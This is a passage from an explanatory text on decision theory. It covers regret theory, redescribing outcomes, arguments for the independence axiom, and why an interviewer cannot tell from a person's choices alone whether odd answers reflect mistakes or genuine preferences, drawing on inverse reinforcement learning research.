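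The interviewee's halving answers mean the same thing under this theory as before. In a 50:50 gamble the two gaps are equally likely, so they balance when they are the same size, and u(400) is still 0.50. In the certainty question, she takes the $400 because she has a 55% chance of being glad she did and a 45% chance of being sorry, by 0.5 in either case.

In the scaled-down question, suppose a separate draw decides each gamble. The $400 gamble alone wins 18.2% of the time, the $1,000 gamble alone wins 7.2% of the time, and both win 1.8% of the time. The formula gives

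(0.182 − 0.018)Q(0.5) − 0.072Q(1),

which is negative if Q(1) is more than about 2.28 times Q(0.5). She then picks the riskier option, because missing $1,000 while holding a losing ticket is bad enough to tip the balance.

The prediction changes if one draw decides both gambles. If tickets 1 to 20 out of 100 win the $400 and tickets 1 to 9 win the $1,000, she would be sorry by 0.5 on nine tickets and glad by 0.5 on eleven, so she should take the safer option, whatever the shape of Q. Rank-dependent utility predicts no change because it uses only each gamble's own probabilities. The interviewer can ask the question both ways to tell the theories apart.

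Tversky and Kahneman ran a test of this kind with 156 money managers, whose payments depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The managers first chose between a sure $25,000 and a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid when the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. Because the same events decided both options, the shared payment cancels out in regret theory, as it does in expected utility. Yet 53% of the managers chose the sure amount in the first problem and the $75,000 bet in the second. Among 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, 46% made the equivalent pair of choices. Regret may still affect people, but it can't fully explain Allais's pattern.

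The theory also permits circular preferences. Suppose the invented interviewee's Q(1) is more than twice Q(0.5), and consider three tickets with equal chances.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble X | $0 | $400 | $1,000 |
| Gamble Y | $400 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Gamble Z | $1,000 | $0 | $400 |

In each comparison, one gamble is behind by 0.5 on two tickets and ahead by 1 on the third. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although all three offer the same prizes with the same chances. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the old argument between Allais and Savage on transitivity and the principle that only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden accept that the theory allows such circular preferences.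 They show that in a generalized version covering choices among more than two options, nobody can use these preferences to trade such a person into bankruptcy.

### Redescribing the outcomes

If people care about what they might have had, an amount of money doesn't fully describe what they get. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explores the possibility that expected utility only appears to fail because outcomes are described too narrowly. Stefánsson's "£0 + disappointment" uses the same idea. In Allais's original problem, the 1% chance of nothing in the first choice becomes a 1% chance of "nothing, when a sure million was available", which has a different utility from plain nothing.

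The utilities still have to be believable. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 1.5, and simply getting nothing has a utility of 0. To fit the deviation, "nothing, when a sure million was available" must then have a utility below −4, so missing the sure million would have to be more than four times as bad as winning it is good. If the person cares less about the extra $4 million, so that $5 million has a utility of 1.2, any utility below −1 is enough.

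A small disappointment is enough to produce both of the invented interviewee's choices. If she turns down a sure $400 and gets nothing, the outcome might have a utility of −0.2 instead of 0. The first halving question also offered her a sure amount, so the same disappointment applies there and u(400) becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.40. In the certainty question, the gamble is worth 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.34, so she takes the $400. In the scaled-down question, the options are worth 0.08 and 0.09, so she takes the riskier one. Any disappointment larger than 0.1 gives the same two choices. But the second halving question offered a sure $160 against $0 or $400, and nobody has asked her how much it hurts to miss $160. u(160) is 0.10 if it hurts as much as missing $400, and 0.20 if it doesn't hurt at all.

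The philosopher John Broome's best-known example shows that redescribing outcomes can make even circular preferences consistent. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. The circle disappears if "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down mountaineering" count as separate outcomes, with the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom.

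The same redescription can remove any circle of preferences, including one that the person produced by not paying attention. If each outcome's description includes what else was on offer, no two choices involve the same outcome, so no set of choices can be inconsistent. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses the objection, which Broome himself raised, that redescription threatens to make the requirements of rationality empty. Redescription also creates a practical problem for the interviewer. Buchak points out that if outcomes can be as fine-grained as one likes and nothing restricts their utilities, the same preferences fit many different utility functions and any probabilities.

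Broome responds by restricting the labels. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is arguably rational to mind being a coward, so Maurice may treat his two ways of staying at home as different outcomes. Someone who preferred home to Rome on odd-numbered dates and Rome to home on even ones, for no further reason, couldn't use the date to distinguish the outcomes.

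To apply this rule to the invented interviewee, the interviewer has to decide whether it is rational to feel worse about getting nothing after turning down $400 than after turning down a 20% chance of $400. An interviewer who thinks it is will treat these as different outcomes and find no violation. One who thinks only the amount of money matters will treat them as the same outcome and conclude that she broke an axiom. The axioms can't settle this, because whether she breaks them depends on the answer. The rule is also unavailable to people in the tradition of David Hume, who think reason can require preferences to be consistent but can't determine which things are worth preferring.

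One could try to get the missing judgments from people instead of from theory. Mongin finds this idea in Allais's phrase "the experimental definition of rationality". An experimenter would record people's choices and considered reasons, use the reasons to identify the people who seem rational, and see which decision rule they endorse. The experimenter would still need a prior standard for recognizing a good reason. But that standard could be about the person, such as whether they understand the problem and reason coherently about it, and it need not include the independence axiom.

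Redescription can also reproduce Buchak's formula exactly. As she explains, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew labels each outcome with the gamble it belongs to and moves the rank weights into its utility. Suppose Rhoda is offered a gamble with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 3, a 30% chance of one worth 5 and a 40% chance of one worth 6. Buchak's formula values it at 4.14 for Rhoda. Pettigrew's method gives the outcomes new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected value is also 4.14. Buchak replies that nobody could recognize these numbers as what Rhoda wants, since the best outcome now has the lowest utility. The new utilities also depend on where the zero of the original scale is set, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from the original utilities before converting them gives −3.4, 0 and 0.4, which puts the outcomes in a different order.

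### The case for independence

These repairs are worth making only if independence isn't a requirement that the interviewee ought to meet. Savage thought it was, and *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, recounts how he convinced himself that his own Allais answers were an error. He imagined a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and also if he knew that the Republican was, so he concludes that he should buy now. Apart from the assumption that people can rank their options, Savage knew of no other principle for decisions "that finds such ready acceptance".

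Savage's own axiom is a close relative of independence for cases where nobody has stated the probabilities. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove that, for a person with complete and transitive preferences, the axiom is equivalent to a rule about options whose possible outcomes are divided into separate events. If replacing option g with option f in any one event, with some fixed payments everywhere else, never makes things worse, then f is at least as good as g overall.

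People's choices with Allais's tickets break this rule. In the second choice, most people consider it an improvement to replace A with B on the 11 tickets when the other 89 pay nothing. In the first choice, A and B pay the same on the 89 tickets, so replacing A with B there changes nothing. B should therefore be better overall, but people take A.

A critic can accept the businessman's reasoning without accepting the rule. Baccelli and Hartmann distinguish it from another rule, which applies when each event settles exactly what the person gets. Under that rule, if f gives at least as good a result as g in every event, f is at least as good overall. Neither rule implies the other. Decision theorists widely regard the second as beyond dispute and the first as the most contentious part of Savage's theory. The election story supports both, because Savage didn't say whether any risk would remain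 once the businessman knew who had won. Someone like Rhoda can agree with the businessman when the election settles everything, but when it leaves her with a gamble, she will say that the gamble's value depends on what the rest of the package guarantees.

Other defenders of independence argue that people who violate it can be exploited. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents money pumps as compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, though not for continuity. The philosopher Rachael Briggs makes a related argument against Buchak, in which a character named Rhoda turns down free information even when offered payment to accept it.

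In Allais's first choice, Rhoda values A at 1 and B at 0.9901. Before she chooses, someone could offer to tell her whether her ticket is one of the 11, and to add a bonus worth 0.005 if she listens. If the ticket is one of the 11, she will choose between a certain utility of 1 and a 10 in 11 chance of 2. She values that chance at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so she will choose B. If the ticket is one of the 89, both options pay the same. Listening therefore amounts to accepting B with the bonus, worth 0.9951, so she would rather refuse and have A without the bonus. But she could have listened, taken the bonus and stuck with A, which would have left her better off whichever ticket she held.

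Buchak answers that this depends on what one takes a person to be. If Rhoda is a series of momentary selves, each of whom controls only its own choice, then no self ever had the option "A with a bonus". Her early and later selves are like two players in a game who each do the best they can and still end up with a result that both like less than another. If Rhoda is one agent who lasts through time, she can decide now to take the bonus and choose A later, and then do so. Buchak holds that Rhoda doesn't choose irrationally in either case. She concedes that one can't accept her theory, treat one's own future choices as fixed and also hold that the norms of rationality apply to the person over time. To carry out her plan, Rhoda must also take A when she would rather have B, which many people will find odd in a theory that starts from preferences.

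Briggs also objects that Rhoda can't simplify her decisions. In Briggs's example, a person is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that might be cursed and might come with a topping. Someone who maximizes expected utility can work out the average value of a cursed yogurt and of an uncursed one, and combine the two. For Rhoda, the value of part of a gamble can depend on the other parts. Buchak replies that the simplification still works when every outcome in one group is worse than every outcome in the other, as it is for cursed and uncursed yogurts. It fails for yogurts with and without a topping, because some outcomes in each group rank between outcomes in the other. She suggests that it is more natural to start with the curse anyway.

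This problem is more serious for an interviewer than the yogurt example suggests. Suppose Rhoda values money in proportion to its amount and would accept $250 in place of a 50% chance of $1,000. Now suppose an unrelated coin toss will decide whether she gets a $10,000 bonus at work, and the interviewer includes the bonus in the outcomes. Her formula now makes the same gamble worth $375, because losing it is no longer clearly the worst thing that can happen to her. An expected-utility maximizer who values money in the same way would value the gamble at $500 with or without the bonus. Everyone has unrelated risks like this, and an interviewer who asks about one gamble at a time ignores them.

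Pettigrew defends expected utility by appeal to accuracy. One bet pays 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Expected utility values each bet at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. If the coin lands heads, the expected-utility figures are each off by 50, and the squared errors add up to 5,000. Rhoda's figures are off by 75 and 25, which gives 6,250. The totals are the same for tails, so her figures are less accurate either way. Buchak answers that the value of a gamble is meant to rank it against others, not to estimate what it will pay. Rhoda cares more about bad results and wouldn't count an error about a good result as equally serious, so weighting the errors equally already assumes the attitude to risk that she rejects.

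None of these arguments forces Buchak to abandon her theory. They show that a person can keep the Allais preferences and remain coherent by her theory's standards, although planning becomes more complicated. An interviewer therefore can't rule out a weighted function on grounds of rationality alone, and must ask how well it describes the client.

### What a richer function costs

Expected utility with a power curve describes the invented interviewee with one number. The certainty question and the scaled-down question have four possible pairs of answers. Expected utility rules out two of them unless she is exactly indifferent, but a rank-dependent function with no restriction on w allows all four. The interviewer could have found weights to match any pair she gave, so the match by itself is weak evidence for the weights.

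Fixing the formula for w helps because, as Tversky and Kahneman warn, a theory with unrestricted curves has too many numbers to estimate for each person. But they also warn that a test with restricted curves is partly a test of the restriction. Their γ of 0.61 is a median for 25 students, and the interviewer can learn little about the interviewee's own γ from her two common ratio choices, because any value from about 0.3 to 0.9 reproduces both. More answers would narrow the range only slowly, because people's answers vary between sessions. When the same students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged 0.55.

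The new function can also fit some answers worse than the old one did. Her original function reproduced her $685 answer to the third halving question almost exactly, but the weighted one gives about $650. The interviewer could attribute the difference to response noise or draw a more flexible curve through the point. Such a curve would have to bend upward near $1,000, and it would add another parameter.

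A fair comparison uses questions that were not used in the fitting. The table gives the predictions of three functions, rounded to the nearest $5. The regret theory predictions use Q(d) = d^1.25, one of many curves that produce her common ratio pattern.

| New question | Expected utility | Rank-dependent, γ = 0.61 | Regret theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure amount as good as a 25% chance of $1,000 | $160 | $270 | $200 |
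| Sure amount as good as a 45% chance of $1,000 | $350 | $375 | $360 |
| Prize that makes a 20% chance as good as a 9% chance of $1,000, with separate draws | $350 | $665 | $415 |
| The same, with one draw for both | $350 | $665 | $360 |

The 45% question is nearly useless for telling the functions apart, because the three predictions lie within $25 of one another. The 25% question separates them much better. If the interviewee repeatedly answers about $160, the weighted function is wrong about her, even though it fits both of her common ratio choices. If she answers about $270, the weighted function has correctly predicted an answer that it could have got wrong. Redescription makes no definite prediction for any of these questions until the interviewer decides how disappointing it is to miss each sure amount, which requires further questions.

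The interviewer should write down the predictions before asking the questions. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust γ, the shape of Q, or the size of a disappointment after each surprising answer, and end up with a function that fits every past answer but fails to predict new ones.

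## Why the answers alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

The weighted function reproduces both of the invented interviewee's common ratio choices, but the interviewer still doesn't know what the weights represent. The interviewee may misjudge chances, treating 45% as if it were 40%, in which case taking the sure $400 is a mistake. Or she may judge the chances correctly and weight them on purpose, as Buchak's Rhoda does, in which case the $400 is what she wants.

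To state the problem exactly, let R be what she wants and D the procedure that turns her wants into answers. If A is the full list of her answers, then

D(R) = A.

The interviewer sees A and would like to know R. An odd answer could come from an unusual R or from a faulty D.

### Two explanations of the same answers

Both explanations below use the same nearly straight utility curve, u(x) = (x/1,000)^0.95, and the same weights w(p).

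| | She misjudges chances | She prefers weighted chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she wants (R) | The highest expected utility | The highest weighted value |
| Her procedure (D) | She replaces each chance p with w(p), then picks the higher total | She picks the higher total, without error |
| Best option for her, certainty question | The gamble (0.45 against 0.42) | The $400 (0.42 against 0.40) |
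| Best option for her, scaled-down question | The 9% chance (0.090 against 0.084) | The 9% chance (0.18 against 0.11) |

Under either explanation, she compares gambles on a single prize by w(p) × u(x), so her answers to such questions would be the same, and asking more of them won't show which explanation is right. The right advice depends on the explanation, because an adviser should talk her out of the $400 if she misjudges chances but not otherwise.

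If the interviewer asked her whether a 45% chance is the same as holding 45 of 100 tickets, her reply would only add one more answer for D to produce. She would probably say yes, but people can know this and still underrate the chance when they choose.

Economists face a similar difficulty, called the identification problem, when they study choices made over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns, which are how much a person values each outcome, how much the person discounts the future, and what the person expects to happen next. With n situations and m possible actions, there are 1 + n(m − 1) + n²m unknown numbers but only n(m − 1) observable ones. For 10 situations and 2 actions, that is 211 unknown numbers and 10 observable ones. Economists make up for the missing information by assuming simple formulas, and often by assuming that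 people's expectations match the true probabilities. That last assumption is false if the interviewee misjudges probabilities.

### Any wants fit any answers

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a person's aims from their behaviour. They show that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some procedure leads from the wants to the behaviour, because a procedure can ignore the wants and always produce that behaviour.

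Other procedures do respond to wants and still fit. Each pair in this table produces exactly the interviewee's answers.

| What she wants | How she turns it into answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing at all | She gives the answers in A by rote |
| To give exactly the answers in A | At each question she does what she most wants |
| To avoid giving the answers in A | At each question she does what she least wants |
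| The reverse of what she plausibly wants | She pursues the reverse of her wants, with her usual biases |

The answers don't rule out these explanations, though nobody would believe them of a real person. The reversal in the last row can even be realistic. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls, which ends the hand. Her call is consistent with wanting to win the hand and with wanting to lose it. If she wants money, she called because Bob is unlikely to have the tens. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she called because his confidence suggests that he has them.

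We could watch Alice play other hands, such as ones where she knew Bob's cards. But that helps only if we assume she has the same aims in those hands and pursues them sensibly. We could also look at how she reached her decision, by checking whether she calculated odds or studied Bob's face. But then we would have to know which processes in her head represent the cards and which represent Bob.

This ambiguity can lead to bad advice, unlike the free choice of zero and unit on a utility scale, which never changes the advice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. If nothing limits what the person might want, then whatever an adviser does, the person could have wants for which the shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

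### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can produce the answers in A by running the simplest pair of wants and procedure that yields them. A few more instructions then turn A into any of the first three pairs in the table, so none of the three is much more complex than the simplest pair. For the reversed pair, the program needs only two minus signs, one in the wants and one in the procedure.

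The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than an interviewer knows. It also assumes that any function from wants to behaviour counts as a procedure, however strange. Finally, the programming language must be a reasonable one, in which operations such as finding the largest number in a list take few instructions. Otherwise, someone could invent a language that expresses the plausible explanation in a single symbol, and Occam's razor would lead to that explanation.

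Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, it would have to include how far a social security number shifts what a student will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. They add that people don't agree on what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky put Allais's problem to people in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

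These considerations show that the plausible explanation is complicated, but not that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. If people really have wants and a procedure for pursuing them, that pair could be the shortest description of what they do, and the empty explanations would be slightly longer because they are built from it. The conjecture also seems too strong, because one could argue in the same way that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, since they could count all of history as the initial state and do without laws.

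The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because whether it is a few symbols longer or shorter depends on whether the language has a built-in search for the largest number or for the smallest. The interviewer's real difficulty doesn't depend on the conjecture. Both explanations of the interviewee contain the same curve and the same formula for w, so neither is noticeably simpler. They differ in whether the formula is part of her procedure or part of what she wants.

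### Armstrong's buttons

Armstrong gives a simple example of the problem in an online post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent can press button 0 or button 1. It starts by pressing button 0 and switches to the other button each time an outsider presses a third button, X.

An observer who knows the agent's complete program still can't tell which of three explanations is right. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X forces it to act against its wishes, as brain surgery might. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or X may change what it enjoys, so that it always does what it wants.

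One reader objected that the agent doesn't want anything, since a retractable pen also has a button that changes what it does, and we don't attribute values to pens. Another proposed that we should speak of aims only for things that choose actions by predicting their consequences, as a chess program does. Armstrong replied that many unexamined human values resemble the agent's, because they shift with circumstances that may or may not matter.

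For the invented interviewee, X is certainty. She picks the safer option when the $400 is certain and the riskier one when it isn't. She may want the riskier option and be distracted by certainty, or she may want the safer one and be confused by small percentages. Or certainty may matter to her, and neither answer is a mistake.

### Errors or several preferences

The last possibility is that she has two preferences that apply in different circumstances. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study explanations of this type in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. In their example, taken from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but they can be explained by two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may have a good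 reason for using two, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably also cooks steak well.

Enough rankings can explain any pattern of choices, because each menu can have its own. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number that works, and treat an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. Let b be any option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each other option a, write a ranking with a first and b second. If the person picks a from some menu, a's ranking explains the choice. If the person picks b, the menu must be missing some option x, and x's ranking explains the choice because b is the best option left. As N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings, so a person whose choices need only two is choosing in quite an orderly way.

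Finding the fewest rankings that fit a person's choices can still miss the real explanation. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, to avoid looking greedy, follows one simple rule. With eight slices, the smallest set that fits contains three rankings, and none of them has to do with greed. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and say that its appeal in the restaurant case also depends on how easily one can describe when each ranking applies.

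The method is also very sensitive to slips. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, points out that a person with one preference and a small error rate may appear to have many preferences. Her remedy is to choose the number of preferences k that minimizes

k + λ × (the number of choices that k preferences leave unexplained).

A new preference ranking is worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. She applies this rule to a study of the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. Five rankings explain every purchase, but the fifth explains only eight, so she treats it as noise.

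Suppose the invented interviewee answers 20 common ratio pairs. She takes the safer option in all 20 certainty questions and the riskier one in 16 of the 20 scaled-down questions. One expected-utility function explains 24 of her 40 answers, while two functions explain all of them. The interviewer chooses the explanation with the lower score, where each function adds 1 and each unexplained answer adds λ. If λ is 0.1, one function scores 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and two score 2, so the interviewer concludes that she has two preferences. If λ is 0.05, one function scores 1.8, so the interviewer concludes that she made 16 errors.

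Liang proves that, with a suitable λ, the method finds the right number of preferences when errors are rare and the preferences are few and different enough from each other. But a suitable λ depends on the error rate, which is part of what the interviewer is trying to find out. The method also treats only deviations that look haphazard as errors. If the interviewee misjudges probabilities in the same way every time, the method will count her misjudgment as a second preference.

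### Assuming that errors are random

To choose between the explanations, the interviewer has to assume something that isn't in the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what it is reasonable to want or do. The most common is that people pursue what they want as well as they can, apart from random errors. In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen described two algorithms that learn a utility function from inconsistent behaviour by treating each inconsistency as a random departure from a true function.

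This inference depends on the assumption that errors have no consistent direction. If that is false, the interviewer will mistake a consistent error for a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that assumes errors are random can predict this person's behaviour well and still conclude that the person values smoking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the method still produces a definite set of preferences, but they need not be the person's own.

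A random-error model like the logit keeps the interviewee's u(400) above 0.45 and treats her riskier choices as errors. But if she misjudges chances, her riskier choices serve her well and choosing the sure $400 is the mistake.

### Listing the biases in advance

Evans and colleagues instead build particular biases into the model. Their simulated person walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat, and usually takes the step with the highest expected utility. The person may have false beliefs, such as that a closed restaurant is open, and may also discount a reward d steps away by dividing it by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

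Discounting of this kind makes people change their minds. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same choice is thirty days away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.2 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes. Unlike a naive person, a sophisticated one foresees this change.

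In one episode, the walker sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. This route is poor whichever place the walker prefers, because another branch of the donut shop was nearer the start. A naive person might take it if they value the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist donuts when they are close. In another episode, the walker reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated person would. If that route leads past a closed noodle shop, the walker may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

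The model starts with a wide range of possible utilities, beliefs, degrees of impatience and levels of random error, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations make the observed route likely. Evans and colleagues compared its results with ordinary people's judgments. When 120 people rated explanations of the two routes, knowing that the walker had gone to the cafe before, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other people, who wrote their own explanations without that background, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the same three types of explanation highest.

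In the last experiment, 50 people saw the walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the cafe, and 54% of the people agreed. A model without impatience would have inferred that the walker preferred donuts. The agreement is modest evidence, because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so an even split is within range. It also shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. The walker was imaginary, so neither set of inferences could be checked against real preferences, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgment.

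When the list of biases is correct, an observer can learn more from a biased person's choices than from a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person would keep away from a hole whichever of two rewards they valued more, so their choice would not show which one that was. An optimist would risk the hole to reach the reward they valued more, and so reveal their preference.

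The method depends on the true bias being on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. An observer whose list contained only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Similarly, if probability weighting is the only bias on the interviewer's list, the interviewer will conclude that the interviewee misjudges chances, because the interviewer had already decided to count probability weighting as a bias rather than a preference.

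### Learning the biases where the aim is known

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person turns wants into actions instead of guessing it. An observer who knows what someone wants in some tasks can work out this procedure, then use it to infer what the person wants in other tasks. The researchers tested the idea on simulated agents moving around grids with good and bad squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, with and without random errors. A neural network learned each agent's way of planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new ones.

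They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average share of the available reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assume that the agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| Assume that the agent makes only random errors | 80% |
| Learn the procedure from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the procedure and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
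| Learn the procedure and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The last method had no assumption to keep it near sensible explanations, and its failure shows the identification problem in practice. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. An interviewer who judges a utility function only by how well it predicts the interviewee's answers could make the same mistake.

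Learning also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. For perfect agents, an exact planner with the right assumption about them recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues did not study real people.

An interviewer could give the interviewee a task with a known aim, such as choosing for a charity that wants the highest average payout. A 45% chance of $1,000 pays $450 on average, so if she picks the sure $400 for the charity, she has misjudged something. The interviewer can conclude that she makes the same mistake with her own money only by assuming that she uses the same procedure in both cases. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. She might calculate carefully for the charity but go by feel for herself, in which case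 the interviewer would take her misjudgment for a preference. She might also let her own liking for certainty affect her choice for the charity, which the interviewer would wrongly count as a mistake.

Another approach is to assume that practice brings people closer to what they want. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined a toddler repeatedly choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The toddler eats the cricket at first and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake, so the later choices are better evidence. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer who watches someone improve over time can reliably infer the person's aims in some settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others. The assumption suits the people in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment who stopped violating independence after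 a few rounds, but not the smoker, whose habit grows stronger with practice.

### Interpreting people charitably

Philosophers have a broader answer, called interpretive charity. Donald Davidson, whose group measured people's utilities in the 1950s, later argued that we can understand others only if we assume that they are mostly right and mostly coherent by our own standards. David Lewis proposed in 1974 that an interpreter should ascribe to a person the beliefs and desires that someone with that person's history ought to have, and that these should give the person good reasons for what they do. Charity rules out reading an interviewee as wanting nothing or wanting to be poor.

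Armstrong and Mindermann think people must rely on something like this, since we often agree about who is being irrational and we can't work that out from their behaviour alone. The online essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* compares the habit with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we treat a thing as rational in order to predict it. But we ascribe preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, so accurate predictions don't show that we ascribed the right preferences.

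An interpreter who relies on charity assumes that the person's standards are close to the interpreter's own. If they aren't, the interpreter will replace the person's unusual aims with ordinary ones and call the difference a mistake. Interpreters' standards also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

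Interpreting the interviewee charitably doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right either. Misjudging chances would mean she has a belief she ought not to have, and preferring to weight them would mean she has an attitude to risk that some people consider unreasonable. Savage would find it more charitable to say that she made a mistake, but Buchak would disagree.

The interviewer could explain the conflict to her and ask whether it reflects a mistake or a preference. In the formal problem, her reply is another item in A. It can settle the question only if the interviewer assumes that her reflections on her choices are a better guide to what she wants than the choices themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of this assumption because people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

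## Showing people their inconsistencies and letting them revise

Savage once had to decide whether one of his own answers was a mistake. In May 1952 he presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris. Dietrich and colleagues recount that during a lunch break, Allais asked him two hypothetical questions about gambles. The probabilities were those of Allais's original problem, and in the version Savage later published, the prizes were $500,000 and $2.5 million. In the first choice, Savage took the sure $500,000. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, the two answers violate one of his own axioms, the one closely related to independence.

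Savage could see why people give these answers. In the first choice, a chance at a very large fortune instead of a large one doesn't seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are almost the same, so the larger prize looks better. He wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory of rational choice must study the cases where it seems to lead them astray, and decide in each one whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. *On rereading Savage* (2021) also uses Allais's problem to bring out what the axioms imply rather than to dismiss them.

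### How Savage changed his answer

Savage pictured both choices as the draw from 100 tickets described earlier. Only 11 of the tickets mattered, and on those both choices came down to $500,000 for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided he would rather have the certain $500,000, so he kept his first answer and changed his second to the 11% chance of $500,000. He still felt drawn to his original answers, but he wrote that in reversing one of them "I have corrected an error".

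The axiom ruled out his pair of answers but did not determine which one he should change. If he had preferred the 10 in 11 chance, the same reasoning would have led him to give up the sure $500,000 instead.

The interviewer can take the invented interviewee through the same steps. In the scaled-down question, 80 of the 100 tickets pay nothing whichever option she picks. On the other 20, she chooses between a certain $400 and a 45% chance (9 in 20) of $1,000, which is the same choice as in the certainty question. If she prefers the $400 there, she should also prefer the 20% chance of $400 to the 9% chance of $1,000.

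This revision could leave her worse off. Suppose she wants the highest expected utility but treats a 45% chance as if it were 40%, as in one of the two earlier explanations of her answers. Then her only mistake was taking the sure $400, and she was right to choose the 9% chance. But when she considers the 20 tickets, she misjudges the 45% again, prefers the $400, and changes her scaled-down answer to match, so her answers are now consistent but both are mistakes.

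The tickets may also change the question if the interviewer first described the two gambles as separate draws, because a single draw now decides both. Someone who cares about regret can reasonably take the riskier option with separate draws and the safer one with a single draw, so a new answer needn't mean the old one was wrong.

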